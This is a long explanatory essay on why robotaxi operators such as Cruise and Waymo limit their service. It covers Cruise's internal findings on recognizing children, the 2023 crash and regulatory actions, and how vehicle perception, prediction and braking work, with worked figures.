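Waymo never had a night-only stage in San Francisco. In early 2022, when Waymo and Cruise could charge only for rides with a safety driver on board, the CPUC limited Cruise's paid rides to night hours but not Waymo's. In December 2022, Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides at any time of day or night, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, according to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*. The commission approved both companies' applications on the same day in August 2023.

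The weather limits were more alike. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that neither company could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain. Fog and rain interfere with cameras and lidar on any company's car, so the shared limit points fairly clearly to the sensors as the reason.

### Thinner traffic and permit stages

Cruise's night hours are the best documented case of an operator limiting service to avoid traffic, because the CPUC noted the lower traffic in its decision. But traffic includes much more than children. The city's case against peak-hour service in 2023 concerned buses and trams, since a robotaxi that stalls in rush hour delays many more passengers. An operator whose cars never hit anyone but often stopped in the wrong place would have as much reason to start at night as one whose cars had trouble with children.

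Permit stages are easier to verify because the permits are on record. Cruise's can be traced by date from free rides to paid night rides to paid rides at all hours, and Baidu's hours in Wuhan widened in a similar way. Staged permits explain why a limit exists and is later lifted, but not why the first stage covers night rather than day, or the reverse. In California the company proposes the stages, so it is hard to tell how far a limit reflects the regulator's caution rather than the company's knowledge of its own cars.

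Companies also expand in stages without a regulator telling them to. Before the November 2026 suspension, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Riders in Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver had city streets only. A Waymo car that can drive on freeways in Phoenix can probably do so in those cities too, so the limit there was probably due more to mapping, local testing or business priorities than to the car's basic design.

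### Known weaknesses

Waymo's storm pauses are the clearest recent example of a limit with a technical cause. On 18 November 2026 the company announced that it was suspending its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars had been unable to get through flooded roads and had caused traffic jams. Outsiders can therefore compare the company's reason with an independent account, and the two agree.

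Waymo paused service again the following Monday, 23 November, this time before the storm arrived. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced the pause the night before. St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, reported that the forecast included king tides, unusually high tides that can worsen coastal flooding. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributed the announcement to both Waymo and the mayor. It is hard to tell from "agreed to pause" who first proposed it. Neither storm was outside the domain Waymo had published in August, which ruled out only widespread snow and ice, so the limit that applied that week was one the company set as it went along.

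Cruise's early testing revealed a longer list of weaknesses. In 2018 The Information used interviews and internal data to describe streets and intersections that Cruise had "blacklisted" for its test cars, which then had a person behind the wheel. Cruise kept the cars away from roundabouts, tunnels, lane merges and intersections with faint traffic lights. It probably avoided tunnels because the cars lost the GPS signal they used to locate themselves on the map. Heavy downpours still grounded the fleet, but a year or so earlier even moderate rain might have. That limit loosened as the cars improved, as one would expect if the cause was technical.

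The same article shows that operating limits do not always reveal a system's weaknesses. Cruise's sensors could not easily tell bicycles from motorcycles, which made it harder to predict how either would move. Cruise knew about this problem with vulnerable road users but had no limit that addressed it. It did most of its testing in the northeastern quarter of the city, which had the heaviest traffic and the largest daytime population, because it wanted to solve the hardest streets first. Having a safety driver made this more acceptable than it would be in a driverless car, but an outsider could not have learned of the problem from the service map.

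Before Tesla launched its robotaxis in 2025, Elon Musk said they would route around intersections they might not handle well, an unusually direct admission that a limit reflected ability. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition claiming that the cars drive too fast in active school zones, with video of several incidents as evidence. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that the review covered about 1,000 vehicles and that NHTSA had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. If the videos show what the petitioner claims, Tesla was sending cars past schools when children were likely to be outside. The lack of a limit there would not be evidence that the cars were good at noticing children.

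### Staff, demand and noise

A driverless service needs remote assistants to respond to queries from the cars and field crews to collect vehicles that cannot move. When there are too few of either, the operator has to restrict the service even if every car is driving as designed.

The best example of staffing limiting a service is the power cut that darkened San Francisco's traffic signals on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before crossing. With so many signals out, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. The company explained this a few days later. Without that explanation, an observer might reasonably have concluded that the cars could not recognize a dark traffic light. Staffing could also explain why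 a company starts with 30 cars or eight hours a night, but outsiders can seldom check this because companies rarely publish how many assistants work each shift.

Cruise's appeal to demand is one of the few commercial reasons with some outside support. The Golden Gate Restaurant Association wrote to the CPUC in favor of Cruise's November 2021 application, and the commission noted the argument that Cruise could offer dependable rides to people who work after hours. This is evidence of night-time demand, but it doesn't explain why Cruise left out daytime customers, who were more numerous. Cruise applied to charge daytime customers in December 2022, just over six months after it received its permit for paid driverless rides.

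Noise can instead be a reason to limit overnight service. In late 2025 Santa Monica ordered Waymo to stop using two charging lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., after residents complained about lights and the beeping of reversing cars, and Waymo went to court over it. The order did not cover rides, but an operator that loses its overnight depots may have to reduce its overnight service. Its hours would then look like a daylight-only rule based on what its cameras can see.

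Some limits have less obvious causes that are unrelated to how well the vehicle drives. When Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in 2025, its rides were free because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and federal vehicle standards kept the company from charging without a further exemption.

### How much a limit reveals by itself

The existence of a limit shows that someone preferred not to run the service beyond it. A limit reveals more when fewer causes could explain it. A tunnel ban has few plausible causes, and a pause during a flood has even fewer. Nearly all of the causes above, except noise, could explain night-only hours, so those hours reveal less.

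A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates why night-only service is weak evidence of trouble with children. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a one-in-five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that such trouble is the main reason for a company's limits. A company with that trouble might be one and a half times as likely to choose night hours as a company with some other worry, since empty streets would help with other worries too. Night-only service would then raise the odds to 1.5 to 4, or about 27 percent. Someone could argue for a ratio of three, but that would raise the figure only to about 43 percent. If the company instead shut down only when schools were opening and closing, and this was 20 times as likely if children were the problem, the odds would rise to 20 to 4, or about 83 percent.

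In practice, the cause of a limit becomes clear when a second document describes the same event. Reports of stranded cars explained Waymo's storm pause, and the DMV's statement about construction zones explained the freeway order. For Cruise's night hours between 2021 and 2023, the second documents are the CPUC's resolutions and the company's own filings. They show that the hours were quieter, that Cruise asked for them and that it later called them a first step, but not what Cruise's engineers thought their cars would do if a child ran into the road.

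## Cruise's internal documents on children

On 6 November 2023, Sam Biddle reported on Cruise's internal safety assessments and chat logs for The Intercept, an American investigative news site. His article, *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children*, quotes short passages. Nobody has published the documents in full, so readers cannot check who wrote a passage, when, or in what context.

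Cruise did not dispute that the documents were genuine. Its spokesman Erik Moser gave his fullest reply to TheStreet, a financial news site, in an article that also ran as the Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* (2023). Moser accused The Intercept of "misrepresenting" Cruise's work and of putting its own interpretation on testing and simulation materials, which strongly suggests that the materials exist.

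In Cruise's defense, engineers write safety assessments to list what might go wrong, so the documents look bad when quoted, and a company that writes frank ones may be safer than a company that writes none. How serious the problems were and what Cruise did about them matter more than the fact that it listed them.

### Detecting a child and recognizing one

SFist (2023), a San Francisco news site, repeated the most quoted line from the assessments: "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children". Cruise staff wrote that the cars still needed to distinguish children from adults so they could be more careful near children. The staff attributed the problem to the lack of a high-precision classifier for "small VRUs" (vulnerable road users).

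In machine learning, a child classifier's precision is the share of the things it labels as children that are children. Software with low precision labels many adults as children, so a car that relied on it would often brake needlessly. Cruise staff may have used the word more loosely, to mean reliability.

Moser answered that the cars had failed at classification, never at detection. "We were always detecting children and pedestrians," he told TheStreet, and said a Cruise car would avoid an obstruction before identifying exactly what it was. The distinction rules out the most alarming interpretation of the documents, that a car would drive on as if a child were not there.

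Cruise's staff worried in internal documents that a car might go too fast at a crosswalk or near a child who could suddenly run into the street. An adult waiting on the curb will usually stay there, but a child may not. Identifying a pedestrian as a child therefore helps only if the car does it before the child moves. A car that treats children and adults alike has no reason to slow down until then, when it may be too close to stop.

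404 Media, a technology news site, described a video of a similar problem, in which a Cruise car accelerated into a crosswalk while two women and two children were slowly crossing. Insurance Journal reported that Cruise said the car had been tracking all the pedestrians and that the company had since made changes to give people on foot more space. The video doesn't show whether the car would have given four adults more room. But if Cruise was right about the tracking, a car can track children and still drive too close to them.

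### Too few children to learn from

Staff also wrote that Cruise had little data on how children behave, such as when they suddenly leave the adult they are with, fall down, ride bicycles or wear costumes. Because the cars encountered few children, Cruise had few events from which to estimate the risk.

Night service makes this problem worse because it keeps the cars away from children, so the company loses encounters from which it could learn how the cars behave around them. According to Cruise's (2022) filing with the CPUC, employees did not begin taking daytime driverless rides until mid-November 2022, when they could ride between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m. The hours cannot fully explain the problem, though, because Cruise had tested by day with safety drivers for years.

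The documents also describe human workers identifying children whom the software had failed to recognize. These workers probably labeled recordings, since a remote worker could not identify a child and warn the car in time. Such labels let a company count its encounters with children and train better software, but they would not have protected a child who was in front of the car when the recording was made.

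### A simulation and a toddler-sized dummy

One assessment dealt with simulations of a Cruise car near a small child. It concluded that "we can't rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child". When a safety driver takes over from an automated car, the company often reruns the drive in simulation to find out what the car would have done alone. The wording suggests such a rerun, which would mean that a real child had been near a real car. Moser denied this, telling TheStreet that none of the material came "from on-road experiences". The quoted sentence is too short to settle whether the simulations were based on a real drive.

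Cruise also admitted to The Intercept that in simulation tests during the summer of 2023, its cars had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the side of the road. The company said that the problem had occurred only in testing and that it had fixed it, but did not say how long the problem had lasted. The admission weakens Moser's claim that the cars were "always" detecting children, because losing track of a child, even briefly, is more than a failure of classification. Companies use simulation to find faults in the software that drives the real cars, so the same lapse could have happened on the road unless the simulator itself caused it.

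In the most concrete finding, a Cruise car on a test drive detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with a side mirror at 28 miles per hour. Since the car detected the dummy, the fault must have come later, in predicting where the dummy would be or in choosing a speed and path around it. This weakens the defense that Cruise's cars always detected children, because detection did not prevent the collision.

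Moser replied that Cruise had already fixed the problem behind each scenario in the article. He also said some of the tests had gone beyond the cars' operational design domain, and that the car in the mirror test had been moving "faster than we were allowed anywhere to go on roads". The speed claim conflicts with Cruise's permits, which had allowed driverless rides at up to 30 miles per hour from June 2022. Moser may have meant a lower limit that Cruise had set for itself, but he did not specify one.

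### Missed children and the human benchmark

After one round of changes, Cruise recorded a higher rate of missed children. Such setbacks are common in machine learning, where a change that cuts false alarms can also make the software miss more real cases. Engineers who measure the result can reverse the change, so Cruise deserves some credit for the finding. But it also shows why Cruise's assurance that it had fixed the problems is hard to judge without before-and-after figures. Cruise told TheStreet that it could not share internal data on the tests.

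Cruise had also not met its own goal of matching a typical ride-hail driver. In public it compared itself with human drivers much more favorably. At a hearing on 7 August 2023, recorded in the CPUC's *Status Conference* (2023), a Cruise representative said the company's cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than the human benchmark and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. She also said the service was safer for passengers than ride-hailing.

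The public figures can be accurate even if Cruise had not met its goal. Collisions with children are too rare to make much difference to a total that covers every kind of crash, and passenger safety concerns the people inside the car. A fleet could do well on both measures while driving worse near children than an ordinary Uber driver. Moser said in a statement to The Intercept that simulations and closed-course tests had shown the cars beating the human benchmark in the critical scenarios for avoiding children. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell which scenarios Cruise counted as critical or how it set the benchmark.

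Finally, Cruise cited an estimate it had made in the summer of 2023, based on on-road performance, that one of its cars might collide with a child once every 300 million miles. It said that it had improved on this since. No Cruise car had hit a child on the road. However, the company had driven only a few million miles without a human in the car, almost 2.1 million of them in San Francisco between 1 January and 18 July 2023, so it would probably have hit no children even if the true rate had been many times higher than the estimate. The estimate also depended on the same small number of encounters that Cruise's own staff had thought too few to judge the risk.

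### The memo about daytime cars

The Intercept reported that, according to a single safety memo, Cruise began running fewer driverless cars by day so that they would encounter fewer children. Cruise judged that this reduced the overall risk without fixing the technical problem. The Intercept linked the memo to cuts that Cruise announced in August 2023 without mentioning children.

If the account is accurate, the memo is rare evidence that a robotaxi company limited its service because of children. It does not explain the night-only permit of 2021, which Cruise applied for long before it carried any passengers by day. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated car safety, objected to shifting operating hours to avoid a hazard.

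Running fewer cars by day reduces how often a fleet encounters children, but it doesn't make the remaining cars any safer around them. Cruise apparently understood this, since it treated the underlying fault as unsolved in the memo.

The Intercept does not date the memo, so it is hard to match to any particular cut. The August cut is much better documented, and its public explanation had nothing to do with children.

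### The fleet cut of August 2023

On 11 August 2023, the day after the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped in a two-block stretch of North Beach and held up traffic in every direction, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site. On 16 August several Cruise cars blocked a garbage truck. Late on 17 August a fire engine with its lights and sirens on hit a Cruise car in an intersection and injured the car's passenger. Cruise's general manager in San Francisco, Greg Dieterich, said the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light.

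The following day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated "recent concerning incidents", and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Hull (2023) reported for Bloomberg that officials had "ordered" the cut. The DMV's statement describes a request, though the department also warned that it could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits.

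The number of cars Cruise ran by day and by night helps to test whether it was trying to avoid children. At the hearing on 7 August, eleven days before the cut, a Cruise manager said the company ran roughly 300 cars at night and 100 by day. Melendez and Guerrero (2023) reported the same figures in *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco*.

| | By day | At night | Night cars for each day car |
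|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2023, as Cruise told the CPUC | about 100 | about 300 | 3 |
| 18 August 2023, maximum agreed with the DMV | 50 | 150 | 3 |

Cruise cut its fleet by the same proportion by day and by night. A company trying to avoid children would have cut the day fleet more and could have left the night fleet alone. Because the ratio of day to night cars stayed the same, Cruise's average mile was no less likely than before to take a car past a child.

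The DMV's request therefore explains the August cut. None of the incidents in Mission Local's account of that week involved a child, although Hull's article also mentioned a video of a Cruise car driving through a crosswalk as children crossed, probably the one 404 Media later described. The DMV may have considered that video along with the blocked streets, but its statement does not list the incidents.

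The memo could still be accurate about some other reduction. Cruise might already have been holding back daytime cars before August, which would help explain why it had only a third as many by day as at night. But the gap could also exist because Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night until 10 August, and because its daytime service was less than a year old. The manager who gave the fleet figures also said Cruise wanted to carry people when and where they wanted to travel, including in the daytime, and he did not mention holding cars back because of children.

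Alternatively, the reduction in the memo may have come after the DMV's cut. The DMV had set a maximum, so Cruise could run fewer than 50 cars by day, and its staff may have decided to do so after the summer's assessment of the risk to children. The memo might also describe the DMV's cut itself and list fewer encounters with children as a benefit. The public record does not show which of these happened, but the memo's date and a count of the cars Cruise ran in each hour of 2023 would probably be enough to tell.

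### The October crash and the end of Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard and moved to the right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved again after the collision. The software was meant to either keep the car still or pull it out of traffic, depending on the type of collision it detected. It wrongly registered a side impact and started to pull over, which made the woman's injuries worse. Like the fault described in the documents on children, this was a classification error, but the software misclassified the crash rather than a person.

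On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing an "unreasonable risk to public safety" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). The DMV had also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging. Moser told TheStreet that Cruise had lost its license over communication about the crash rather than over safety, but the DMV had also cited safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide on 26 October.

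The recall covered 950 vehicles and changed only the software that responds to collisions. Cruise estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It estimated that its cars would hit a child once every 300 million miles. By these figures, the fault was 3 to 30 times as likely to cause harm as its cars were to hit a child, so it was reasonable to deal with the fault first. But the fault had been in the software since October 2021, and Cruise identified it only after the crash. An estimate made in advance, including Cruise's estimate for children, covers only the failures that a company has thought of.

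Cruise removed many of its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Whether anyone investigated

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators after the crash. The firm and its consultants reviewed about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the firm's report, writes that it did not address wider questions "such as the safety or safety processes of Cruise". The material on children was therefore outside its scope.

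NHTSA's defects office opened an investigation into Cruise's behavior around pedestrians on 16 October 2023, three weeks before The Intercept's article. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) attributes the decision to two crash reports and two videos posted online, including the video of the women and children in the crosswalk.

On 27 November, three weeks after the article, NHTSA investigators sent Cruise *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023). They demanded every document on the cars' ability to identify and predict the behavior of children, people who had fallen and people wearing unusual clothes. For each close call, they asked which people the car had detected and classified correctly throughout, and why it had failed with any of the others. They also requested all tests, simulations and assessments of the alleged defect, which should have included much of what The Intercept had seen.

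The letter mentions media reports among the agency's sources without naming any. The question about children may have come from the article, or from an industry group's guidance on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, which a footnote cites. Either way, the agency had asked Cruise for the evidence that outsiders lacked. Cruise requested more time, and NHTSA's *ODI Response* (2023) granted six extra weeks for part of the answer because of the amount of data involved.

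Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis* reported that NHTSA closed the case on 14 January 2025, weeks after General Motors decided to shut the business down. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, a category that includes near misses. Five were collisions, three of which caused injuries, and the car had tried to avoid the person in all five. The summary does not give the pedestrians' ages or any finding about children. NHTSA closed the case because the recall had addressed the cars' behavior after a collision and none of Cruise's software was still in use on public roads.

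## How a robotaxi detects a person and tells a child from an adult

Cruise said in its defense that its cars always detected children and only had trouble telling them from adults. Detection and classification are two steps in a longer process, and software can fail at any point in it. This section follows that process using the example of a five-year-old, 1.1 meters (3 feet 7 inches) tall, waiting on a curb 50 meters (164 feet) ahead of a robotaxi.

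### What the sensors return

Most robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, though Tesla's rely on cameras. A camera records color and texture, so software can read a traffic light or pick out a school backpack, but a single image doesn't directly measure distance. Lidar produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions on the surfaces its laser pulses hit. Radar uses radio waves and can measure how fast an object is approaching or receding, but it gives much less detail about the object's shape.

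Lidar beams spread out, so the gaps between rows of points grow with distance. The gap equals the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle between rows, so rows 0.2 degrees apart are about 17 centimeters apart at 50 meters. At that distance, about six rows hit a five-year-old and about ten hit an adult 1.75 meters tall. If the points are equally far apart sideways, each row puts about two points on a child 30 centimeters wide and about three on an adult 50 centimeters wide, which makes roughly 12 points on the child and 30 on the adult. At twice the distance, each gets only a quarter as many.

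Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), who introduce a set of road images from around Grenoble in *Descriptor*, give the equivalent formula for cameras. A person's height in pixels is the focal length times the person's height times the number of pixel rows, divided by the distance times the height of the sensor chip. In one of their thermal cameras, a 1.75-meter adult is 28.8 pixels tall at 50 meters and a 1-meter child is 16.5. Ordinary cameras on robotaxis are much sharper, and the table assumes one that is 3,840 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view.

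| Distance | Lidar rows, child (1.1 m) | Lidar rows, adult (1.75 m) | Camera pixels, child | Camera pixels, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m (66 ft) | 16 | 25 | 183 | 291 |
| 50 m (164 ft) | 6 | 10 | 73 | 116 |
| 100 m (328 ft) | 3 | 5 | 37 | 58 |

These numbers are for a person in full view. A parked car in front of the child may leave only one or two rows of points. Narrow objects return relatively few points even in the open. In tests of a roadside lidar with 128 rows, *MR-LiDAR* (2026) found that a bicycle 20 meters away returned about as many points as a car 40 meters away.

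### Detecting a pedestrian

A neural network, a program that engineers train on labeled examples, turns the sensor data into a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the car miss more people, while lowering it makes the car brake more often for shadows and mailboxes.

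Detection tends to fail when the sensors return little data. *Walking Further* (2026), a study of recognizing people by their gait, reports that lidar returns from pedestrians become extremely sparse beyond 30 meters and that most existing detectors perform poorly on them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested camera-based detectors and found that they missed more people when any joint was out of view, when the person's legs were together, or when the person stood side-on to the camera. A child waiting at the curb to cross, half hidden by a parked car, could easily meet all three conditions.

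### Why a child can look like an adult

Size is the obvious way to tell a child from an adult, but a person's apparent size in a single image also depends on distance. A five-year-old at 50 meters can look as tall in the picture as a 1.75-meter adult at 80 meters. *MonoLoco* (2019), a study of locating pedestrians with one camera, calculates the error from assuming everyone is of average height. The estimated distance is wrong by the same proportion as the assumed height, so if the same child were 20 meters away, a system that assumed an average adult's height would estimate 32 meters. This error is dangerous because the car would appear to have more room to stop than it has. Camera-only systems can reduce it by using the point where the feet meet the road, several cameras, or the car's own movement.

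Lidar can use its distance measurements to estimate height, but only to within about one row of laser points. With rows 17 centimeters apart, a ten-year-old of 1.4 meters and an adult of 1.5 meters can appear equally tall. Height is also a poor guide to age when an adult crouches or uses a wheelchair, or when a child rides on a parent's shoulders. A child in a stroller appears as part of a different shape, and a costume can hide the body's outline.

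Neural networks also need examples to learn from, and driving datasets contain few children. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labeled more than 90,000 people in six commonly used datasets and found children extremely underrepresented. Some datasets do not label children at all, and *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) rejected three well-known pedestrian datasets for that reason.

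Even where age labels exist, they are guesses, because annotators judge age by appearance. *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026), which describes a recent pedestrian dataset, separates children from adults without using facial features. Fernández Llorca and colleagues considered only people who filled at least 3,000 pixels of an image, because annotators had disagreed more about small figures in earlier work. The five-year-old at 50 meters would fill about 1,500 pixels in the camera assumed above, so a human annotator might also be unsure of the right label at the distances where an early warning would be most useful.

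*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed public figures on how well detectors find adults and children, and its updated comparison includes detectors from 2026. The detectors were tested on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in a class with fewer false alarms. A standard lidar-only detector scored 81.2 for adults and 0.1 for children. Combining lidar with a strong camera-based detector raised the scores to 89.2 and 32.1. Beyond 30 meters, the combined system scored 63.9 for adults and only 1.5 for children.

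The score drops when the detector labels a child "adult" or an adult "child", so a score of 32.1 does not mean that the system missed two-thirds of the children. When the researchers removed the penalty for "child" labels that landed on other pedestrians, the score rose to 44.7. They also found that detectors most often confused rare kinds of pedestrian with adults, which supports Cruise's claim that a car can detect a child without recognizing that the pedestrian is a child. But their analysis matched any pedestrian box within two meters of the child, and children often stand beside adults. In some of the apparent mislabelings, the detector may have correctly labeled an adult and missed the child.

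These are research detectors trained on a small public dataset, so their results show how hard the task is, not how well any robotaxi performs it. Waymo has far more data, but Ma and colleagues note that its public dataset labels only three common classes, so outsiders can't use it for the same test. The missing labels are not evidence that Waymo's cars lack a child class.

### What darkness takes away

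Darkness affects cameras most. In low light, a camera must either use a longer exposure, which blurs anything moving, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. Headlights mainly light the area straight ahead, and low beams point down at the road. Waymo (2026) says its newest cameras can pick out detail in deep shadow even while facing high beams, but it gives no figures for pedestrians.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it measures shape equally well by day and by night (*LiDAR for Crowd Management*, 2026). Dark clothing reflects less of the laser light at any hour. Waymo (2021) said its lidar could detect a pedestrian on an unlit street a block away. Radar also works in the dark. Thermal cameras detect body heat, which makes people stand out at night, but Arbez and colleagues warn that the contrast fades as the air approaches body temperature. Waymo does not mention a thermal camera in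 its account of its latest sensors.

Lidar is good at locating a person but poor at recognizing what kind of person it is, and Ma and colleagues got most of their improvement on children by adding a camera. Because cameras work less well in the dark, a car with all three sensors should keep most of its ability to detect people at night but lose some of its ability to tell children from adults. It may also have been trained on less night driving, since only 11.6 percent of the annotated moments in *nuScenes* (2019) were recorded at night. A night-only robotaxi would therefore encounter few children, but it would probably be worse at recognizing them.

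### Tracking and prediction

A single detection gives little more than a position. To learn how a person is moving, the software links detections over time into a track, which records the person's path and speed. Lidar typically scans ten to twenty times a second, and a usable speed estimate takes a few scans. Tracking fails when a person is hidden behind a van, when the software swaps the identities of two people who cross paths, or when it drops a track and starts again. Cruise admitted that, in simulation, its cars had briefly lost track of children at the roadside.

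Prediction turns the track into several possible paths over the next few seconds, usually with a probability for each. The simplest method extends the person's current motion in a straight line. This works for an adult walking steadily across the road, but it predicts that the five-year-old standing at the curb will stay there. *VLM-VPI* (2026), a proposal for using a language model in encounters with pedestrians, cites research showing that children behave less predictably than adults and accept shorter gaps in traffic. It also cites an early neural network that predicted pedestrians' behavior one second ahead with 79 percent accuracy.

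### The Tempe crash

The best-documented failure of this chain happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road. The safety operator had been looking down, and phone records show that she was streaming a television program. The NTSB's report reconstructs what the software did in the last six seconds before the crash.

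Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 miles per hour, and the software labeled her a vehicle. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the label became "other", the category for unknown objects. Over the next few seconds the label alternated between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle", back to "other" and back to "bicycle". The software never labeled her a pedestrian, because it was not designed to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

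Each time the label changed, the software discarded the woman's movement history when it predicted her path. Without that history it could not calculate her speed or direction, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

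Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second before any emergency braking, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. By the end of that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

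The system detected her despite the darkness. She became visible on the forward camera only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar had detected her more than three seconds before that. At 2.6 seconds before impact the car was still about 160 feet away, and it could have braked to a stop in under 100 feet even within the system's self-imposed braking limit. The wrong label mattered so much because the prediction software depended on it completely.

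Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake immediately in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Waymo's current design also depends less on a single label. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the part of the system that interprets the sensors combines their data over time and passes on both the objects it has identified and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can hold far more information than a label. Such a system could keep evidence that something is small and moving toward the road even while its label is in doubt.

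Mistaking a child for an adult should be much less harmful than what happened in Tempe, as long as the software predicts that either may cross. The mistake becomes dangerous if the software makes different predictions for each, for example that an adult standing still will wait but a child may not.

### Choosing a speed

The last step turns predictions into steering, braking and speed, within the limits of physics. A car's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is the time between the child coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it begins to slow, and the second is the braking distance, which quadruples when the speed doubles.

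Suppose the five-year-old runs out from behind a parked car 40 feet ahead. In the table, t is an assumed half second, and a is 23 feet per second squared (7 meters per second squared), the limit Uber had set in Tempe.

| Speed | Before braking | Braking | Total | Outcome at 40 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 11.0 ft | 10.5 ft | 21.5 ft | Stops with about 18 feet to spare |
| 25 mph | 18.3 ft | 29.2 ft | 47.6 ft | Hits the child at about 13 mph |
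| 30 mph | 22.0 ft | 42.1 ft | 64.1 ft | Hits the child at about 23 mph |

Harder braking would lower the impact speed. Police estimated that the Volvo could have braked at 0.92 g on that road, about 30 feet per second squared. At that rate, the car traveling at 25 miles per hour would need about 41 feet to stop and would hit the child at around 5 miles per hour.

Faster software also helps. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. But at 30 miles per hour, halving the response time to a quarter of a second would only reduce the impact speed from 23 to about 17 miles per hour. Driving at 22 miles per hour with the original half-second response would avoid the collision, although the car would have to choose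 that speed before any sensor could detect the child.

### Models that blur the steps

Early automated driving systems used separate programs for these steps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how companies once had one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another for traffic lights. Waymo has since merged them into fewer, larger models. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further by building end-to-end systems, in which one neural network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands.

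Waymo has also researched this approach. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents its model EMMA, which takes camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and outputs the points the car should drive through next. Such a model does not need a pedestrian box or a child label. If the human drivers in its training data slowed down near children, it may learn to do the same without anyone defining what a child is. However, its behavior is harder to check. When a modular car fails to slow for a child, engineers can look up whether it detected the child and what label it assigned. With a pure end-to-end model, they see the car's speed but have to work out the reason for it.

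Waymo's cars now use one component that quickly fuses sensor data into objects and embeddings, and a slower vision-language model that handles unusual situations by interpreting the scene, much as a chatbot interprets a photograph. A third component predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path, and a separate system checks each plan against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo says the vision-language model is too slow to control the car directly. It could not react in time to a child who darts out, but it might recognize that a school is letting out and prompt the car to slow down beforehand. Waymo has described the model rerouting a car around a burning vehicle, but has not said whether it does anything similar near schools.

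Explicit objects in the system make that safety check possible. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car "immediately detected" the child it collided with in Santa Monica in January 2026. Explicit objects also let Waymo make this claim, which an operator with a pure end-to-end system would find harder to support.

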